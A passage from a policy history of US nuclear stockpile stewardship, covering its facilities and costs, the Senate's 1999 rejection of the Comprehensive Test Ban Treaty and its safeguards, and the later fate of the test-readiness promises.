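The computer simulation combines the results of the new experiments, and it must agree with each of them and with the records of more than 1,000 old nuclear tests. Tarter proposed to judge the programme partly by whether its codes could "predict" old tests, including failures, with fewer fudge factors. This is a real check, especially if the scientists running the code do not know the result in advance, but it is weaker for a condition that no old test covered, such as a fifty-year-old pit.

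Ageing also makes the calculation harder. A two-dimensional model can describe a new warhead because it is roughly symmetrical, but decay is uneven and requires a three-dimensional one. Robert Barker, a former weapons designer at Livermore, told the senators that the plan required about 100,000 times more computing capability than the laboratories had when the plan began.

Finally, the plants replace parts that have worn out or soon will. Reis said that about half the programme went on making parts and modernising the plants, and that nearly every part of every weapon would eventually need replacing. New parts are risky because suppliers close and materials change, so an "identical" copy may differ without anyone noticing. When engineers refurbished the W76, the most numerous warhead in the arsenal, they worked hard to restore the original process for making one of its materials, code-named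 Fogbank. The official in charge told the Congressional Research Service that his team copied old processes as exactly as it could where it did not fully understand them.

### The main facilities

| Facility | Purpose | Early plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, Livermore | Recreate the conditions of a thermonuclear explosion on a tiny scale | $2.1 billion, by 2002 | $3.5 billion, March 2009 |
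| DARHT, Los Alamos | X-ray a mock primary from two directions as it implodes | $30 million for two simple machines | About $276 million; first machine in 1999, second in 2008 after repairs of about $90 million |
| Advanced computing, all three laboratories | Simulate an ageing warhead in three dimensions | 100 trillion calculations a second by 2004 | Reached in 2005; an annual programme with no single construction cost |

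The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a laser the size of a stadium. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a gold cylinder smaller than a dime, which gives off X-rays that crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. The goal was ignition, which the project defined as getting at least as much energy out of the fuel as the laser put in. *National Ignition Facility*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, gives the early figures. A later GAO report, from April 2010, blamed weak management for further cost increases. The cost of the separate campaign to achieve ignition had risen from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion, and the campaign had slipped a year, to 2012.

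DARHT, the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, has two X-ray machines at right angles, so that scientists can see an implosion in something closer to three dimensions. Construction began in 1988, before the test ban. *DARHT* (Burns and Funk, 2022) puts the first cost estimate at $53 million, whereas the Energy Department's inspector general puts it at $30 million. Citizens' groups sued over the facility's environmental effects, and a court halted work from January 1995 until April 1996. The department then decided that the second machine should take four pictures in quick succession instead of one, so some of the cost increase paid for a better machine. Michael Burns, who ran the project for eight years, naturally stresses this. But the second machine broke down electrically within months of its official completion in 2003, because faulty monitors had led engineers to test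 its parts at about 18 percent below their intended voltage.

In both projects, managers moved unfinished work into other budgets, so the official totals are too low. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Dual Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test Facility* (2003) found at least $57.5 million of DARHT costs in other budgets. A project official admitted that they had known the money was inadequate but had not asked for more because that might delay or kill the project. At NIF, managers moved the cost of the concrete radiation-shielding doors from the construction budget to the ignition campaign. The Energy Department nevertheless gave NIF an award for finishing within cost and schedule. POGO, a watchdog group, called the project "the most egregious rubber baseline" in its *Letter to DOE Secretary Steven Chu*.

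Computing went better. By the early 2000s the laboratories had simulated a complete warhead explosion in three dimensions, although Schlesinger had told senators that even the planned computers could not do this. Livermore's El Capitan, which became the world's fastest computer in 2024, performs more than a million times as many calculations a second as the programme's first big machine did in 1996.

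### How much money the promise brought

When Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, his administration promised about $4.5 billion for stewardship in fiscal year 1999, not counting the construction of a new tritium source, and said it would use that sum as the baseline for later years. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, said the five-year plan ran about half a billion dollars a year above the existing level.

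Congress kept its commitment to fund stockpile stewardship even though the treaty failed. It appropriated $68.9 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2008, an average of $5.3 billion a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was slightly more than presidents requested.

In fiscal year 2025 the same part of the budget, called Weapons Activities, received about $19 billion. Inflation explains only part of the increase, since $4.5 billion in 1999 is worth about $8.5 billion in 2025 prices. Much of the rest pays for new warhead programmes and for rebuilding the factories that the safeguards left out, including the capacity to make plutonium pits. Not all of the $19 billion is a cost of giving up tests, because a country that still tested would also need factories.

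### What the programme has shown

NIF achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when its laser delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to the target and the fusion reaction released 3.15 megajoules. Later shots released considerably more.

This was ten years after the campaign's deadline. Tarter had told Kyl that ignition would test whether weapons scientists could predict the outcome of a complicated experiment. By that standard they failed in 2012, when the capsules did not ignite as their simulations had indicated they would. Fusion capsules were a new problem, though, whereas the warheads were tested designs. The laboratories kept certifying the stockpile throughout the decade without ignition, so either they needed it less than its promoters had implied or they were relying on judgement to make up for its absence. In 2010 officials told the GAO that missing the deadline would have no immediate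 effect but that only ignition experiments could settle some important uncertainties about older and refurbished weapons.

The work on plutonium may be the programme's most useful result. In 1997 Barker told senators that the laboratories did not understand how plutonium aged, and nobody had a sample much more than fifty years old. The laboratories then added a more radioactive form of plutonium to some samples to make them age faster, and compared them with old pits. In 2006 they concluded that most pits would last at least 85 to 100 years. JASON, the scientific advisers who had studied small tests in 1995, reviewed the work and agreed that most types would last at least a century. In 2019 JASON was more cautious, calling for further research on ageing and urging the government to restore pit production as quickly as possible in the meantime.

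Two outside panels have assessed the programme as a whole. In 2002 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under a test ban if it devoted enough resources to the task. A second panel reported in 2012 that the technical ability to do so was better than the first had expected. Both panels, like the directors, made their conclusions conditional on funding. Their findings concern existing types of weapon, as does the refurbishment record. For example, the government finished refurbishing the W76 in 2018 without a nuclear test.

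Brandon Williams, who heads the agency that oversees the laboratories, told senators before his appointment in 2025 that he would not advise resuming explosive tests and would rely on the scientific evidence. After President Trump called for testing that autumn, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests he had in mind would not involve nuclear explosions. Both men answer to the president, so their statements reflect policy as much as technical judgment, but neither argued that the warheads needed a test. The laboratories are still investing in ways to assess warheads without explosive tests. *Upgrades underway* (Gibson, 2026) describes a first round of improvements to DARHT between December 2025 and March 2026.

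### Criticism from both sides

Many critics have called stewardship an overpriced payment to the laboratories. A 2012 New York Times report, *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress*, put NIF's running costs at roughly $290 million a year and quoted doubters who called it the National Almost Ignition Facility. The criticism has some merit, because the people who told the president what stewardship needed would also spend the money, and few outsiders could check their estimate. Barker replied that those who claimed the job could be done more cheaply had often spent their careers trying to abolish the weapons. That may be true of some of them, but it does not explain the cost overruns.

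Schlesinger, who opposed the ban, gave a better reply. He thought stewardship was a good programme whether or not the country gave up testing, because scientists had never fully understood what happens inside a nuclear explosion. On that view, much of the money was not a concession. NIF was probably the clearest concession, because it did the least to fix any particular warhead and the most to attract scientists, as safeguard B intended.

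The Western States Legal Foundation, a Californian disarmament group, argued in a study with Greenpeace that the laboratory experiments were intended to get around the limits of a test ban. Robinson, then Sandia's director, noted in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* that the treaty does leave room for new designs.

In practice, this freedom extends only to designs a director will certify. Tarter said he might certify a repackaged version of a tested design without a new test, but that a major departure would need several. The United States has kept to repackaging, which can still be useful to the military. In 1997 it fielded a modified B61 bomb that could penetrate the ground before exploding. The W93, a planned submarine warhead, will also rely on nuclear components derived from tested designs. The critics were therefore right that a test ban with stewardship would not freeze the arsenal,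 though it has kept designers close to tested designs.

Supporters of testing argued that stewardship could never replace it. Schlesinger thought confidence in the stockpile would inevitably decline over the decades. Barker objected that without tests nobody would learn whether stewardship gave the right answers, and Senate staff heard similar doubts from inside the programme. When asked how they would know that they had failed, one official said, "We do not have an acceptable answer yet." According to Barker, Reis had asked several groups of eminent scientists about the chances of success, and most thought they were better than 50 percent, provided Congress funded everything.

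The directors conceded part of this. Hecker wrote in 1997 that confidence had already fallen somewhat since the last test, though to a manageable degree, while Reis told the same hearing that he was at least as confident as in 1993. But testing had never provided as much certainty as its defenders seemed to remember. The United States used to run about one test a year to check weapons already in the stockpile, and Schlesinger himself said there had never been an adequate statistical basis for measuring reliability. Tarter pointed out that the country had not tested anything above 150 kilotons since the 1970s, yet nobody doubted its larger warheads. Experts trusted them because of earlier tests, an understanding of the physics and the designers' judgement, and stewardship extends the same reasoning to smaller yields.

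Schlesinger said he was worried only about the decades after the next one. Those decades have now mostly passed, and the government has not withdrawn any warhead for lack of testing. That is fairly good evidence for the programme, although it depends on the laboratories' judgement, since nobody has detonated a refurbished warhead. Almost everyone who designed a weapon and saw it tested has retired.

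### What France and Russia did

France gave its weapons scientists a final series of tests to prepare for a ban, something Hecker had wanted and never got. It held six tests in 1995 and 1996, then closed its Pacific test site and ratified the CTBT in 1998.

France's substitute, the Simulation programme, has the same main parts as the American one: a large laser near Bordeaux, which began experiments in 2014; an X-ray facility that France now shares with Britain; and supercomputers. Since its final test series, France has deployed two new warheads, one for aircraft and one for submarines, without testing either. Both use a deliberately robust design that it tried out in that series. The final tests thus let France go further than the Americans without testing again, but they did it considerable diplomatic harm.

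Russia has published much less about what it promised its weapons institutes. It ratified the treaty in 2000 and continued subcritical experiments at its Arctic test site, and it has been building a laser meant to be more powerful than NIF. Traditionally, though, it replaced its warheads often. Schlesinger put their expected shelf life at 10 years, against about 20 for American ones, and said that Russia was still making thousands a year. Barker thought this might leave the Russians better off, because they had planned to rebuild their weapons and had decades of tests in which to check that the copies worked. Hecker, who worked closely with Russian laboratories after the Cold War, thought the Russians were as worried about ageing warheads as the Americans were.

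## The Senate's rejection of the comprehensive ban in 1999

When the Senate debated the comprehensive ban in October 1999, the laboratories had been running stockpile stewardship for about four years. President Clinton offered six safeguards, including a plan to leave the treaty if the warheads needed testing. The Joint Chiefs had asked for four in 1963. The chiefs supported the 1999 treaty, and the three laboratory directors said they could accept stewardship as a substitute for testing. The treaty still received only 48 of the 67 votes it needed.

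### Two years' delay and a sudden vote

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 September 1997, but Jesse Helms of North Carolina, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not hold hearings on it. He wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to the 1972 treaty on missile defences and with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, both of which he also opposed. Clinton asked for a vote in his 1998 State of the Union address. By 1999 the Democrats were pressing hard, and all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter to Helms. Bob Smith of New Hampshire, an opponent of the treaty, complained that they had threatened to hold up every other bill.

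The Democrats wanted hearings before a vote, and Joseph Biden of Delaware, the committee's senior Democrat, had drafted a resolution calling for hearings in 1999 and final action by 31 March 2000. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, instead offered a vote within days. According to Helms in the Congressional Record (1999) for 13 October, Lott showed his proposal to the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, on 29 September. The Democrats objected the next day, consulted the White House, won an extra week and more hours of debate, and accepted on 1 October.

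The agreement needed unanimous consent, so any senator could have blocked it. Daschle said the Republicans had forced his party to choose between this timetable and filibustering a treaty it had spent two years asking the Senate to consider. Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, a Republican who supported the treaty, said in the Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October that Lott had not wanted to schedule the vote. Specter said other senators had urged and perhaps goaded Lott, who finally agreed when the treaty was sure to lose.

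The Armed Services Committee held hearings on 5, 6 and 7 October, and the Foreign Relations Committee heard eleven witnesses on the 7th. Daschle compared that one day with the 23 days the Foreign Relations Committee had given the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 14 it had given the Chemical Weapons Convention. Helms replied by comparing hours of floor debate, with 22 for the test ban, 18 for the Chemical Weapons Convention and 9½ for the START treaty on long-range weapons.

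Both men could be right, but time in committee matters more for a safeguards package because that is when senators usually bargain over conditions. Biden recalled that they had worked out 28 conditions for the chemical weapons treaty before it reached the floor; they had worked out none for the test ban.

### What the witnesses said

General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the chiefs supported ratification "with the safeguards package". Specter asked him privately whether serving under Clinton had influenced his judgement. Shelton answered that he could always retire rather than state views he did not hold.

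Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty, according to a list that Biden submitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000). They were Colin Powell, John Shalikashvili, William Crowe and David Jones, who in 1978 had told the Carter White House that a comprehensive ban was not in the American interest. Two other former chairmen, Thomas Moorer and John Vessey, opposed the treaty. Vessey wanted the United States to keep developing new warheads, with a few low-yield tests. The treaty banned those tests, so no safeguards package could have satisfied him.

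The three laboratory directors appeared on 7 October. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, asked each of them whether he could rely on stewardship instead of tests if the safeguards were in place. Paul Robinson of Sandia said, "I will accept it as a substitute". Bruce Tarter of Livermore said yes, after reminding Levin that deciding on the treaty was the senators' job. John Browne of Los Alamos said yes, if the government provided sustained resources and kept safeguard F, the promise to consider withdrawing from the treaty.

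John Warner of Virginia, the Republican who chaired the hearing, asked Browne, Tarter and Robinson when the new tools would be ready. Browne and Tarter expected to be in the best position between 2005 and 2010, and Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years. Browne said that nobody knew whether ageing plutonium parts would fail gradually or all at once. Tarter called stewardship "an excellent bet" but not a sure thing.

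The New York Times then reported in a headline that experts thought a test ban could impair the safety of nuclear arms. On 8 October the directors issued a joint statement, which the Congressional Record (1999) reprints. They said there could never be a guarantee, but they were confident that a fully supported programme would let them maintain the deterrent without tests. On the Senate floor that day, Warner read out the directors' estimates from page 50 of the hearing transcript, and Biden read out their answers to Levin from page 59. Both senators quoted accurately, since the directors had described a risk and also said they were willing to take it. Smith of New Hampshire, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the laboratories, said he was "not willing to accept any risk."

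Robinson had the most reservations of the three. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) reports that Robinson asked senators, if they approved the treaty, to make the safeguards more formal, give Congress a continuous role in assessing the stockpile, and specify which activities the treaty allowed. He would also have preferred a limit set at the smallest detectable explosion, because he thought other countries might test below that level while the United States kept to zero.

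The opponents' most influential document was a letter from six former defence secretaries, all of whom had served under Republican presidents: James Schlesinger, Frank Carlucci, Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney, Caspar Weinberger and Melvin Laird. The letter was printed in the Congressional Record (1999) for 6 October. The secretaries predicted that confidence in the warheads "would inevitably decline" under a permanent ban, citing ageing weapons, inexact replacement parts and the loss of people with test experience. They expected stewardship to slow the decline but not prevent it. They warned that allies who lost faith in American protection might then build their own weapons.

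The six former secretaries compared untested warheads with the Navy's torpedoes before the Second World War. The Navy had tested the torpedoes too little because it lacked money, and it needed nearly two years of war to fix them. The comparison fits new warheads better than existing ones, whose designs the laboratories had tested before the 1992 halt in testing. The former secretaries did not discuss safeguard F, Clinton's remedy for the loss of confidence they predicted.

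### The attempt to postpone

Three other former officials, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, asked the Senate's leaders on 5 October to put off the vote until after that Congress ended. They pointed out that only 23 of the 44 countries whose ratification the treaty required had ratified it, so it would not take effect soon whatever the Senate did, and waiting would do little harm. Many senators in both parties liked this idea but could not agree on terms.

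Helms announced his condition on 7 October. Clinton had to ask the Senate in writing to return the treaty to him and not consider it again during his presidency. Clinton had already told senators over dinner that he would struggle to explain such a promise to American allies. On 8 October he publicly refused, saying that Republicans wanted a letter from him "to cover the political decision they have made".

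A few days later Clinton formally asked for a delay but did not meet Helms's second condition. On 12 October Daschle offered to leave the treaty alone for the rest of that Congress, barring extraordinary circumstances that he and Lott would define together. Republicans already suspected that Democrats would revive the treaty in the 2000 election campaign. Daschle's suggestion that the previous day's coup in Pakistan might qualify as an extraordinary circumstance probably did little to reassure them.

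Some opponents also had a legal reason to insist on a vote. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Helms argued that the United States would remain bound unless the Senate rejected the treaty outright. Daschle replied that only the president could end that obligation, so a vote would make no difference.

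The last compromise, which would probably have deferred the treaty until 2001, failed on 13 October, according to the Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Warner, who opposed the treaty, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, had sought a delay. Daschle said more than 51 senators had signed their letter. But cancelling the vote required unanimous consent, and James Inhofe of Oklahoma had promised to object.

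The Democrats had one more chance to stop the vote, because the Senate had turned to other business and Lott needed a majority to return to the treaty. His motion passed by 55 to 45, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. If Daschle's count was right, at least seven of those Republicans had signed the letter asking for a delay.

### Amendment 2291

The resolution that reached the floor on 8 October contained the treaty and its annexes but none of the safeguards (Congressional Record, 1999). Biden had assumed that Clinton's whole package would be the starting point. Instead, the Democrats had to use their one permitted amendment to restore it.

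Biden introduced amendment 2291 for Daschle on 12 October. The Congressional Record's *Amendment to the CTBT on the Advice and Consent of the Senate* (1999) gives the full text, which made the six safeguards conditions "binding upon the President". The first five closely followed Clinton's wording. The sixth turned safeguard F into a yearly procedure:

1. By 31 December, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy would tell the president whether the stockpile was safe and reliable, after consulting the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command. The president would pass their answer to Congress within 30 days.
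2. If they could not certify the stockpile, they would say whether they thought tests were necessary.
3. They would give their reasons and include any minority views.
4. If the president decided that tests were necessary, he would have to consult the Senate promptly and withdraw from the treaty.

Clinton had said only that a president would be "prepared to withdraw". The amendment would have required withdrawal, but only if the president decided that tests were necessary. Biden overstated this when he told senators that a president "doesn't have a choice", since a president who wanted to stay in the treaty could decide that tests were unnecessary. The amendment would still have made that decision harder, because Congress would have seen any dissent from the laboratories.

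Biden argued for his safeguards amendment as though he would have to win a vote, but Helms said, "We do not have any problem with the safeguards", and asked the Senate to adopt them at once. Biden nearly had to object to the immediate adoption of his own amendment, because he had 91 minutes left on it and colleagues waiting to speak. Helms let him move the time to the main debate, and the Senate adopted the amendment without objection but rejected the treaty the next day.

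Helms gave up nothing by agreeing, because the conditions would take effect only if the treaty passed, and he was confident it would not. His agreement therefore doesn't mean that Republicans thought the safeguards were adequate, though it suggests that the wording of the package was not why they opposed the treaty.

The package also gave senators little new reason to support the treaty, because Clinton had delivered much of his concession four years before the vote. Congress had funded stewardship since 1996 and showed no sign of stopping if the treaty failed. Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, where two of the three laboratories are, voted no without putting their budgets at obvious risk.

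### Doubts about stewardship

The opponents' most common argument was that nobody yet knew whether stewardship would work. If that was why they voted no, they should have been willing to reconsider once it was shown to work, and some said they were. John McCain of Arizona, who had voted for START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, said in the Congressional Record (1999) for 12 October that he would consider a ban when verification was credible and there were proven alternatives to testing. Orrin Hatch of Utah said that science might one day match what the country learned from tests, but that "that time is not now."

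However, the Democrats had heard the same directors, and no Democrat voted against the treaty. The opponents also did not call for a return to testing. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a government news summary, found a consensus among Senate Republicans two days after the vote that the United States should continue its moratorium. A country that has stopped testing depends on stewardship just as much without a treaty as with one. But a president can end a moratorium at any time, so doubts about stewardship are a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a pause.

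### The treaty's unlimited duration

On 13 October, having failed to get a delay, Kissinger wrote to Helms that he could not recommend a comprehensive ban "of unlimited duration". He called the right to withdraw "more theoretical than practical", because presidents are reluctant to abandon any treaty, especially one with many members. Smith of New Hampshire pointed out that the United States was still keeping to the 1972 missile defence treaty, although the other party, the Soviet Union, no longer existed. Hatch dismissed safeguard F as a "vaguely worded escape clause".

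These objections explain why the best safeguard in the package persuaded so few opponents. It would work only if a future president was willing to withdraw from a popular treaty, and the opponents did not believe any president would be.

On 8 October Specter, replying to Jon Kyl, quoted a 1958 letter in which President Eisenhower proposed to stop testing "not just for two or three years, but indefinitely". Later that day Helms stressed that no earlier administration had proposed a ban that was both permanent and zero-yield. The letter shows that the idea of a permanent ban was not new, but it does not refute Helms, because Eisenhower's government had wanted to allow small underground tests.

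Permanence troubled senators in 1999 because this treaty would end every kind of test, including tests of weapons the country meant to keep. Duration cannot have been the whole problem, since the 1963 treaty also had no end date and 80 senators voted for it. President Carter cut his proposed ban to three years and still did not win over its American opponents.

### Weak verification

On 3 October the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Warner said the intelligence agencies had decided they needed a new estimate and would finish it in late 1999 or early 2000. Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, had spoken to the CIA's director and insisted that no new assessment existed. Both statements could be true, since the estimate was unfinished, and a pending estimate was a better reason to wait than to reject the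 treaty.

Opponents also disliked the inspection rules. An inspection would need the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. The United States had wanted inspections to go ahead unless two thirds of the council voted no. Helms quoted John Holum, the administration's own arms control director, who had said in 1996 that the United States could accept the verification terms "barely".

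Some claims about cheating were exaggerated. Helms said that a country could hide a 60-kiloton test, four times the Hiroshima yield, by setting it off in a large cavity. He applied the greatest muffling effect known, a factor of about 70, to the one-kiloton explosions that the monitoring network was designed to detect. But the American experiment that demonstrated the effect, in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, used less than half a kiloton. Hiding a blast more than a hundred times larger would require an enormous cavity, and the same factor might not apply at that scale.

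Defense Secretary William Cohen, a former Republican senator who had opposed a testing moratorium in 1993, accepted that very small tests would escape detection, but he was confident that the United States would detect testing on a scale that could undermine its deterrent. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether undetectable tests mattered.

Republican senators unanimously approved the Moscow Treaty in 2003 even though it had no inspections of its own, so weak verification alone was not enough to make them reject a treaty. The Moscow Treaty required little that President Bush did not already want to do, whereas the test ban would have taken away an option that many Republicans valued. Senators seem to ask for more verification when a treaty requires their own side to give up more.

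### Partisanship

If partisanship explains the rejection, senators should have divided by party on procedure as well as on the merits, and expert testimony should have changed few minds. The vote to return to the treaty fits this explanation closely. Specter had warned on 8 October that rejecting the treaty would be "catastrophic", yet five days later he voted with his party to bring it to a vote. So did the other three Republicans who then supported it, whom the Congressional Record lists as John Chafee of Rhode Island, James Jeffords of Vermont and Gordon Smith of Oregon.

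The Democrats were just as united. Biden teased Republicans for trusting scientists to shoot down incoming missiles but not to maintain a warhead on a laboratory bench. He admitted that many in his own party believed the reverse. Earlier that year, the Senate had also tried Clinton after his impeachment, and both parties were looking ahead to the 2000 election. Daschle called the forced vote a partisan attempt to embarrass the president.

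Yet a Republican Senate had approved another of Clinton's treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, by 74 to 26 in April 1997. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for it, although Helms opposed it and critics called it unverifiable. Some of the test ban's critics also had no partisan motive. Deutch and James Woolsey, who had both run the CIA for Clinton, spoke against the ban.

Richard Lugar of Indiana's vote is the hardest to explain by partisanship alone. He was among the Senate's most respected experts on arms control and had backed earlier treaties, so he was the obvious Republican to endorse this one. On 7 October he announced that he would vote no. He regretted that the Senate was voting then, but he thought the treaty was unverifiable and would harm the arsenal. Slade Gorton of Washington told the Senate that he agreed with Lugar completely. An article that Helms's side put into the record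 called Lugar's statement "the kiss-of-death", and the statement probably gave other Republicans a respectable reason to vote with their party.

### The White House's preparation

Clinton announced his safeguards in August 1995, but four years later he had no prominent Republican to vouch for them. His allies demanded action on the treaty, then agreed to a date for the vote even though they lacked the votes to win. On 6 October, a week before the defeat, the White House assembled Nobel laureates and generals to praise the treaty, but it needed the support of Republican senators. Gorton complained that Clinton had given "shockingly little attention" to explaining how the treaty served American security.

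The administration had limited control over events. Helms could refuse to hold hearings for as long as he chaired the committee, and without them there was no natural occasion to negotiate conditions. But the White House could have talked to individual Republicans without his permission, as Kennedy had done in 1963.

Better preparation would probably have avoided the vote, but it is less clear that it would have secured the treaty's approval. Daschle said that nearly 60 senators wanted to postpone the vote. Even if all of them had eventually supported the treaty, it would have been at least seven votes short.

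The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests how these explanations fit together. Senators had serious doubts about that treaty too, but they spent months negotiating conditions to address them. In 1999 they had similar doubts and no negotiation, so a Republican who was uneasy about the test ban had little reason to break with the party. The parallel is imperfect because the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons but intended to keep its nuclear ones indefinitely, so even long negotiations might have failed.

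### The same points in 1963

| | Limited ban, 1963 | Comprehensive ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the banned tests | Underground tests, already under way | Stewardship, whose main tools were 5 to 20 years off |
| Undetected cheating | Possible, but the chiefs thought the likely gains minor | Possible at low yields, and senators disagreed about whether it mattered |
| Duration | Unlimited, with 90 days' notice to leave | Unlimited, with six months' notice to leave |
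| Republican senators in favour | 76% | 7% |
| Preparation | Kennedy courted the chiefs and Republicans, then answered senators' worries in a letter | No agreed conditions, and the safeguards went in the day before the vote |

Expert support was, if anything, stronger in 1999 than in 1963. Livermore's director had testified against the 1963 treaty, whereas all three sitting laboratory directors gave the comprehensive ban qualified support. In both years two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs opposed the treaty or had strong doubts about it, but in 1999 four others endorsed it. The chiefs' backing, which may have been necessary for ratification in 1963, was not enough to secure it in 1999.

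The list of safeguards had changed more in content than in length. Stockpile stewardship had replaced underground testing, and the program's managers said they would not know for years how well it worked.

The 1963 treaty also had an obvious benefit, an end to most fallout. Biden reminded his colleagues that Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader at the time, had supported it by quoting Lincoln's advice to ask whether a measure had "more evil than good". By that test the comprehensive ban was harder to defend, because the United States had stopped testing seven years earlier and the treaty would bind nobody until other reluctant countries ratified it. Its main expected benefit was slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, and opponents could dispute that forecast.

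### The Shalikashvili report

The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reported that Clinton promised after the vote to keep fighting for the treaty and to continue the moratorium on testing. In 2000 his administration asked General Shalikashvili to find out what might change senators' minds. He consulted senators from both parties and reported in January 2001, about two weeks before Clinton left office.

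He still thought the treaty would make the country safer, and he proposed no changes to its text. He recommended steps that the United States could take alone, aimed at the main objections of 1999:

- For stewardship, steadier funding, an early decision on a plant to make plutonium pits, and strict control over changes to existing warheads.
- For verification, more money for monitoring, and work with other countries to make activity at their test sites easier to understand.
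- For unlimited duration, a joint review by the administration and the Senate ten years after ratification, and every ten years after that. If grave doubts remained about the treaty's value, the president would be prepared to withdraw.
- For the lack of political groundwork, closer work with Congress and a senior White House official responsible for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

The pit plant would have filled a gap, since none of Clinton's six safeguards covered the factories. The ten-year review was also ingenious, because the United States could review its own membership without other countries' consent. Their objections had defeated its attempt to write an easy exit after ten years into the treaty. But the review did not fully meet Kissinger's objection, because it still relied on a president's willingness to leave. It also did nothing for those who, like Vessey, wanted to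 test new designs.

Colin Powell gave the most important reply at his confirmation hearing that January. He had endorsed the treaty as a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs and was now George W. Bush's choice for Secretary of State. He praised Shalikashvili's ideas on stewardship and said the new administration would pursue them but would not ask the Senate to approve the treaty in the coming session. The National Academies study that Shalikashvili had requested came out in 2002 and supported him on both stewardship and monitoring. By then the White House opposed ratification, and the treaty stayed with the Foreign Relations Committee.

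## Keeping the promises, staying ready to test and leaving the treaty

When the Senate rejected the comprehensive ban in 1999, it also discarded the conditions that would have bound later presidents to Clinton's six safeguards. The United States has kept most of those promises anyway, yet it has dropped some that were attached to treaties the Senate approved, so a safeguard's legal force is evidently a poor guide to how long it will last. In 1992 the United States stopped the underground tests that the Senate's 1990 resolution had called for, and in 1993 Congress outlawed spending on the readiness for atmospheric tests that Kennedy had promised in 1963.

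### Letters, declarations, conditions and laws

No law obliged Kennedy's successors to honour the promises in his 1963 letter.

The successive versions reprinted by the Congressional Research Service show that the Senate's 1990 declaration asked for less than the chiefs had. It no longer required underground tests to be "comprehensive" or "aggressive", and it kept a weaker readiness promise that President Ford had introduced in 1976. The safeguard for the laboratories did not change.

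Steeves, an Air Force fellow at Los Alamos, argues in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (2020), a study of test readiness, that the 1990 safeguards are still legally binding because the Senate never ratified a later set. If so, the United States has been violating the first of them since 1992. The argument is hard to accept because senators declared that safeguards "should be an important ingredient" in decisions about programmes and money, which left the decisions to later governments.

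Clinton's safeguards of August 1995 were a policy statement, which any successor could have dropped. A written presidential directive to government departments is more durable. Steeves cites a Justice Department opinion from 2000 that a directive stays in force under later presidents until one of them changes it. Clinton signed a directive on test readiness in November 1993, and its target was still official policy in 2025.

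The binding conditions that Biden proposed in 1999 would have applied only if the United States joined the treaty. They also could not have provided money, which only Congress can appropriate.

A statute applies with or without a treaty, although a later Congress can repeal it and some statutes specify when they end. The 1992 law on testing lifts its ban if another country tests after September 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that several countries have done so. India was the first, in May 1998, so the law has not prohibited American tests for the past 28 years. The halt in American testing has lasted because successive presidents chose to continue it.

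| Legal form | Example | Who can undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's letter | Kennedy's assurances, 1963 | Any later president | Ford weakened the readiness promise in 1976 |
| Declaration in the Senate's resolution | The 1990 safeguards | Later governments, using the discretion in the wording | Underground tests stopped in 1992 |
| Policy statement | Clinton's safeguards, 1995 | Any later president | Mostly kept |
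| Binding condition | Amendment 2291, 1999 | No president alone, while the treaty lasts | Never took effect |
| Statute | Yearly assessments of the stockpile, 2002 | Congress | Still followed |

### Readiness for atmospheric tests

The Joint Chiefs asked for readiness in 1963 because the United States had recently let it lapse. In January 1960, about fifteen months into the informal halt to testing, the Defense Department decided it could no longer justify keeping the Pacific test site at Eniwetok ready to resume atmospheric or underwater tests within 12 months. The Atomic Energy Commission planned to cut contractors there from 450 to about 300. According to a history by William Ogle, the United States dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American testers found their own return to testing "technically agonizing,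 operationally painful, and economically very costly".

After the LTBT, the government worked seriously to avoid a repetition. Much of the work centred on Johnston Atoll, southwest of Hawaii. The *Facilities and Support Requirements Plan*, known as the Gray Book, listed the construction, purchases and funding needed for a "timely reaction" to a decision to resume Pacific tests. By its ninth edition it filled three volumes. Under an agreement of September 1965, the Defense Department would provide aircraft, ships, communications and weather data, while the Atomic Energy Commission would assemble, arm and fire the devices.

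This effort lasted about six years. In October 1969 the two agencies agreed to cut the programme's funding and accept a longer delay before tests could resume. Officials testified that the reasons were both technical and budgetary. The Air Force took control of Johnston Atoll on terms that let the testers return, and the facilities there received the lowest feasible level of maintenance. The agencies planned to lend out their buildings in Hawaii.

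Nobody could easily have accused them of breaking Kennedy's promise, since he had never said how quickly tests should be able to resume.

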